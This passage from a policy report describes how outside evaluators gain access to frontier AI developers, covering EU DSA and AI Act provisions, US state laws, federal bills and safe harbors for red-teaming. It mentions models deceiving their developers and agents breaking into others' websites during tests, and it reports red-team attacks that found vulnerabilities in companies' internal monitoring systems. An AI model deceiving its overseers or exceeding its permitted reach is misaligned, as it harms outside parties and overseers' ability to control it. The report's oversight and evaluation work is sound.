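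More documents might not have narrowed the range much, because Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret the evidence and disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Using them might have helped it judge whether better benchmark scores carried over to open-ended work. When insiders don't know the answer either, the evaluator should report a range and explain what new measurement would settle the question, so that the developer can start making it before the next assessment.

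Narrower exercises have produced firmer results. In March METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI with similar success. The company can usually confirm within days whether a vulnerability works. Three weeks was enough to disprove any claim that these systems had no weaknesses, though it would not be enough to prove such a claim.

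Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat, because outsiders cannot redo an interview or search a private log. Evaluators can at least save their search terms, code and interview questions so a second team with the same access could check the result.

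The AI Evaluator Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, so readers will be able to compare its pilot with others. Readers should check the answer to each condition rather than rely on a mention of AEF-1. The Forum's letter lists METR's Frontier Risk Report among the early adopters, and that study allowed companies to withdraw without public disclosure.

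### A checklist

Before signing, an evaluator should have written answers to these questions, and a developer should be ready to give them:

- Which safety claims will the evaluator check, and can they add new questions as evidence comes in?
- Which models, checkpoints, logs and documents are available on the first day, and how quickly will the company answer further requests?
- Can the evaluator speak to staff alone, and do staff have written rules about what they can say?
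- Who pays for salaries, computing and travel, and does the evaluator have any other business with the company?
- On what grounds can the company reject a member of the team?
- Which categories of information can the company redact, and how many days does it have?
- What happens if the company will not attest to something an employee said?
- Can the evaluator publish results about models that the company uses only internally?
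- Who settles disputes, and can the evaluator take the full findings to the board?
- If either side ends the work early, can the evaluator announce it and explain why?

Before relying on the published report, a reader should look for:

- a list of what the evaluator requested and did not get
- the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator agreed with it
- a statement of whether the hidden evidence is more or less reassuring than the public evidence
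- the evidence that would have disproved each claim, and whether the evaluator could have seen it
- any mistakes that the company corrected after reading a draft
- the evaluator's financial, professional and personal ties to the company
- the models and dates that the conclusions cover

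## How to use a statutory right of access to platforms and AI developers

A statutory access right obliges an organization to show certain material to a specified group of outsiders, whereas embedded evaluators depend on what a developer agrees to. No AI law in Europe or the United States yet gives private evaluators such a right of access to a model. The closest working precedent is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. It lets researchers request data from the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and will cover ChatGPT from January 2027.

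### Who qualifies under Article 40

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes two ways for researchers to get data from these services. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the service, such as posts, and researchers apply to the company for it. Article 40(4) covers data the company keeps private, and a regulator decides whether researchers get it.

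The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of the private data researchers can request, including what individual users saw, how a service personalizes its recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of tests run before a new feature launched. But the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or the company's measures against them. The Act's list of these risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

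Applicants for private data have to meet seven conditions, and the first applicants found this harder than they expected. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own attempt in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened, and were rejected on February 19, 2026.

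| Condition | What helps to prove it | The TikTok team |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher belongs to a research organization | Employment contracts, in a language the deciding regulator accepts | Failed |
| They are independent of commercial interests | A declaration that deals with this particular project | Failed |
| They disclose their funding | The funder, the amount and the duration | Passed |
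| They can keep the data secure and confidential | A commitment letter from the university and a data protection assessment | Failed |
| They need the data and the time period requested | A reason for each type of data, and for not using another source | Failed |
| The research concerns a systemic risk or a measure against it | A clear link to a risk on the Act's list | Passed |
| They will publish the results free of charge | A plan for what to publish and how to protect people's data | Failed |

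Two members of the team had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure, so they probably understood it better than most applicants. They worked full time at universities but failed the first condition because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure that the university undertakes, and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small evaluation nonprofit may not employ any of these people.

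### From application to data

Suppose that in 2027 a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether a new filter reduced how often ChatGPT's search answers showed teenagers material encouraging self-harm. Each EU country has a regulator for the DSA, and the one where the company is based makes the decision. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the decision belongs to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The request would run as follows:

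1. The psychologist applies through an EU website, either to the Irish regulator or to the Dutch one. The Dutch regulator can only give an opinion and pass the application on.
2. Within 80 working days, the Irish regulator either sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the psychologist why it will not. It can extend this deadline if it gives reasons.
3. The reasoned request sets a date for access and the form it will take. OpenAI might have to send a file, or let the psychologist work in a secure research facility. OpenAI can suggest an arrangement, but the regulator chooses.
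4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator has 15 days to answer.
5. If OpenAI still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, the mediation must start within 20 working days and end within another 40. If the two sides do not agree, the regulator's decision stands.

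OpenAI could also go to court at any point. Matheson, an Irish law firm, writes in its guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may need to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives. Without a court case or an extension, the steps above can take nearly eight months.

The rule on trade secrets is the part most worth copying in an AI law. A company's commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter security or a different form of access. By contrast, AI developers' agreements with embedded evaluators mostly deal with trade secrets by letting the company remove them from the report.

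Researchers can struggle to describe data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated propaganda, warns that this could lead to refusals, because applicants must explain why they need each item. The academics who worked with Facebook on the 2020 election faced the same problem. The rules therefore require each company to publish a catalog of its data, and researchers can also request data that the catalog leaves out. The catalogs are still superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by the data researcher Katrin Weller. Applicants can also look for clues in a company's risk reports, patents and job advertisements.

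### The record since October 2025

Regulators had received 49 applications for private data by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that they had approved none by September 16. The 80-working-day limit had expired by then even for applications submitted on May 19, so regulators must have rejected each application, sent it back, extended its review, or missed the deadline.

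The campaign group AlgorithmWatch describes making a data request in the first week of the new rules, so it had probably not yet received the data. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), however, describes the group as already using its access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

The delay is partly due to limited capacity. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), so one national regulator has to judge most of the requests. It also has reason to be careful with the first few, since companies may challenge them in court. Still, after almost eleven months, the new procedure had produced no approved requests for private data, and no request had reached the companies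 for them to refuse.

Researchers have been able to apply to companies for public data since 2023, but the companies decide who qualifies, so this legal right can work much like a voluntary program. X, formerly Twitter, has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that companies justify refusals by reading the law narrowly and arguing that a project is not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU.

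In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. X has challenged the decision in court. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, avoided a fine by making binding promises. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also broken the data access rule. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal scholar's running summary of the law.

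Researchers have also tried suing. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, public data about the coming German election. X challenged the order, and the dispute continued after the election. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act themselves. A researcher with a deadline therefore shouldn't rely on a lawsuit, and should also report a refusal to the Commission.

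Companies can also contest whether the strictest rules apply to them. Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando lost such cases in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The court rejected another challenge from the adult site Stripchat in October 2026.

Regulators have had more success when they demand data for their own use. In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide figures, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the orders in the High Court and lost, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The ruling doesn't entitle outside researchers to the figures.

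### What researchers can ask OpenAI for from January

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because about 159 million people in the EU use its search function. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the service's systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year, and give researchers data under Article 40.

This is the first law that lets outside researchers request private data from a leading AI developer through a regulator. They could ask for records of which sources ChatGPT cites, how often its filters block an answer, or what OpenAI learned from testing a new feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. That would let researchers request much more data, but OpenAI may well dispute the classification.

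The right will help less with the questions METR and Apollo Research ask. A model that deceives its developer during internal coding work does not obviously count as a risk posed by a search engine in Europe, and a model OpenAI uses only internally is not part of the service. An evaluator could try to connect a request about these questions to public security, which is on the Act's list. A request for records of how the public product behaved would be much easier to defend than one for weights or training checkpoints.

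A nonprofit research body such as METR might qualify, and Bruns notes that applicants do not have to be in the EU. A commercial auditing firm probably would not, because it would struggle to show it was independent of commercial interests. But OpenAI could hire such a firm for its annual audit, and the Act requires companies to give their auditors all relevant data and answer their questions.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

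Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the developer of a general-purpose AI model has to keep about the model, and any other information it needs to check that the developer is obeying the law. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. To do so, it can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

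A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed some of the Act's other deadlines, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026).

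As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer for refusing access. It may have used Article 91 privately, since it can request information without announcing the request. Four months is also a short time, and the Act encourages officials to talk to a developer before making a formal demand.

Neither article gives a private evaluator its own right of access. But the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and they would have the same access as the Commission. They would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so they might be unable to publish much. An evaluator who finds a serious problem through ordinary testing can bring it to the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts whose formal alert can lead the Commission to investigate. A company that builds products on a model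 can file a complaint about the model's developer, so an evaluator might find it useful to work with such a company.

### What the Code of Practice promises

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in another way.

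Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also promise to give some evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards. They agree to publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators.

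The Code uses only general terms such as "appropriate" to describe how much access evaluators should get, so a developer could claim that black-box access is enough. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that would give developers and evaluators a more definite standard, and the Commission could adopt them in its guidance without changing the law.

An evaluator can use the Code now. They should apply under the developer's published criteria, state which safety claim they want to test, and explain why the test requires each kind of access they request. If the developer refuses, they should ask for the reason in writing and send the correspondence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The evaluator cannot force the developer to grant access, but the Commission can take the refusal into account when deciding whether the developer is following the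 Code.

### California, New York and Illinois

Most duties under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law.

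Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can say so. But one that promises outside testing in its framework and doesn't do it can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so evaluators should read these frameworks closely and report broken promises to the state's attorney general. The law also requires developers to describe and justify any redactions in published documents, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

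New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers. State officials will learn about incidents sooner than in California, but the act gives outside evaluators no access.

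Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law doesn't entitle any particular auditor to the work, so a developer could pass over a demanding evaluator for a less demanding one. The best time for an auditor to negotiate is before accepting the job, when the developer still needs an auditor to meet its legal deadline.

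| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who can see unpublished material | What a private evaluator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | In force; covers ChatGPT from January 2027 | Researchers whom a regulator approves | A right to apply, for noncommercial research |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Nothing, unless the Commission appoints them |
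| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators whom the developer accepts | Published criteria to apply under |
| California's SB 53 | In force | State officials, for incidents and risk summaries | Published promises to hold developers to |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | State officials, for incidents | More published information |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer's independent auditor | Access only for the auditor that does the work |

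### Proposals before Congress

The AI news site Transformer describes three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

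The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies could not remove them, which would make them similar to the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared METR. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, which could persuade companies to invite more testing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, evaluators would not be inside companies before mid-2028.

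Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) makes a similar proposal. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would give evaluators time to work with a model while their findings could still affect how the company used it.

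It matters a great deal whether the right of access belongs to government employees or private organizations. Government evaluators can be prosecuted for leaking secrets and have a regulator's backing, while private evaluators can usually publish more and do not answer to a minister or a president. A law could combine these advantages by letting the regulator accredit private organizations, as the DSA does with researchers, and giving them the same access as its own staff. METR and similar groups should ask for this in any federal bill, because a right that belongs only to the government could leave them as dependent on invitations as they are now.

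### Should access be compulsory?

Voluntary access covers only the companies willing to grant it, and their rivals avoid the burden. Amodei and other executives have an interest in a law that puts the same burden on their competitors, but that doesn't make the argument for one wrong. A law could also settle terms that evaluators have struggled to negotiate, such as who approves publication and how quickly a company must answer a request. Mandates have worked on reluctant organizations before when the law named who could demand access and set heavy penalties for refusal.

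The most serious objection to a statutory right of access is security, because a developer could not turn away an evaluator it considers careless. The DSA addresses this by requiring applicants to prove that they can protect the data, and by letting the regulator keep the data in a secure facility. An AI law could do the same without ever requiring a developer to hand over its weights. It would also have to address tests that harm outsiders, as happened during the UK institute's evaluations, so a legal right to test should come with a duty to monitor the test and stop it if necessary.

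Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a new rival cannot, so they sometimes welcome rules that keep competitors out. The state laws mostly avoid this problem by covering only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which an audit costing about a million dollars is a small expense. The power to block a model is easier to abuse than a right to inspect one, because a government could block models to favor a friendly company. Anyone who shares Sacks's worry could therefore reasonably support access rights while opposing licensing.

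Evaluators can also be captured by the companies they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how it had supervised banks. His 2009 report found that some supervisors stationed at the banks had become too deferential to them, and that staff were afraid to speak up. Government evaluators inside an AI company would face the same pressures, and many would know that the company could double their salary. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would having someone outside the company review their conclusions.

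Critics also fear that compulsory audits will turn into paperwork. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The law let employers decide whether it covered their software, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it. Europe's large platforms do publish their yearly risk assessments and audits, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built an AI tool for searching them.

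An audit law can reduce this problem by requiring auditors to test specific claims and publish what the company refused to show them. It also needs someone to check the auditors, as American inspectors did with the firms that audit Chinese companies. Illinois has until 2028 to set up similar checks, though one state may lack the staff.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. As a very rough estimate, if eight developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the audits would take 20 person-years annually. The field could probably supply that, but many of those people are already evaluating these companies, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of them. Illinois's delay gives firms time to train staff. If Congress required audits, continuously embedded evaluators and tests before every release all at once, developers would probably get inexperienced evaluators.

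A less familiar danger is that a legal minimum could replace better access that companies already give. X withdrew its free research tool in 2023, as the DSA's obligations were about to begin, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how much harder platform research became as a result. Both companies had commercial reasons, so the DSA may have had nothing to do with their decisions. But METR's current access at Anthropic is deeper than anything in the state laws, and a company that wanted to reduce such access could point to a weak statute and say it was complying fully. A good law would set a minimum for everyone and require companies to publicly explain any withdrawal of existing access.

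### Safe harbors for testing without permission

Many researchers do not need special access because they can learn a good deal by testing a public model. But a thorough test often breaks the developer's rules. A researcher who sends a chatbot 500 prompts about self-harm looks much like a user with bad intentions, and the company may close the account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, they would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting a university or other independent body approve researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. More than 350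 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

American law has changed little since then. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks, so that they could test AI models for bias and other faults. The Office declined, largely because it thought the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption would not remove. Private efforts have gone further. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that developers can adopt.

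The most detailed promise so far is in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is a good limit to request in any contract, including one with a developer that has not signed the Code.

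A safe harbor gives a researcher no new access. The researcher with 500 prompts could finish the test and publish the results, but still could not read the model's raw chain of thought or try a version that only employees use. The promise also binds only the company that makes it. If a model under test breaks into somebody else's website, as several did last summer, the website's owner can still sue or call the police. Before testing an AI agent that can act on the internet, a researcher should seal the test environment and get permission from the owner of every outside system the agent might reach.
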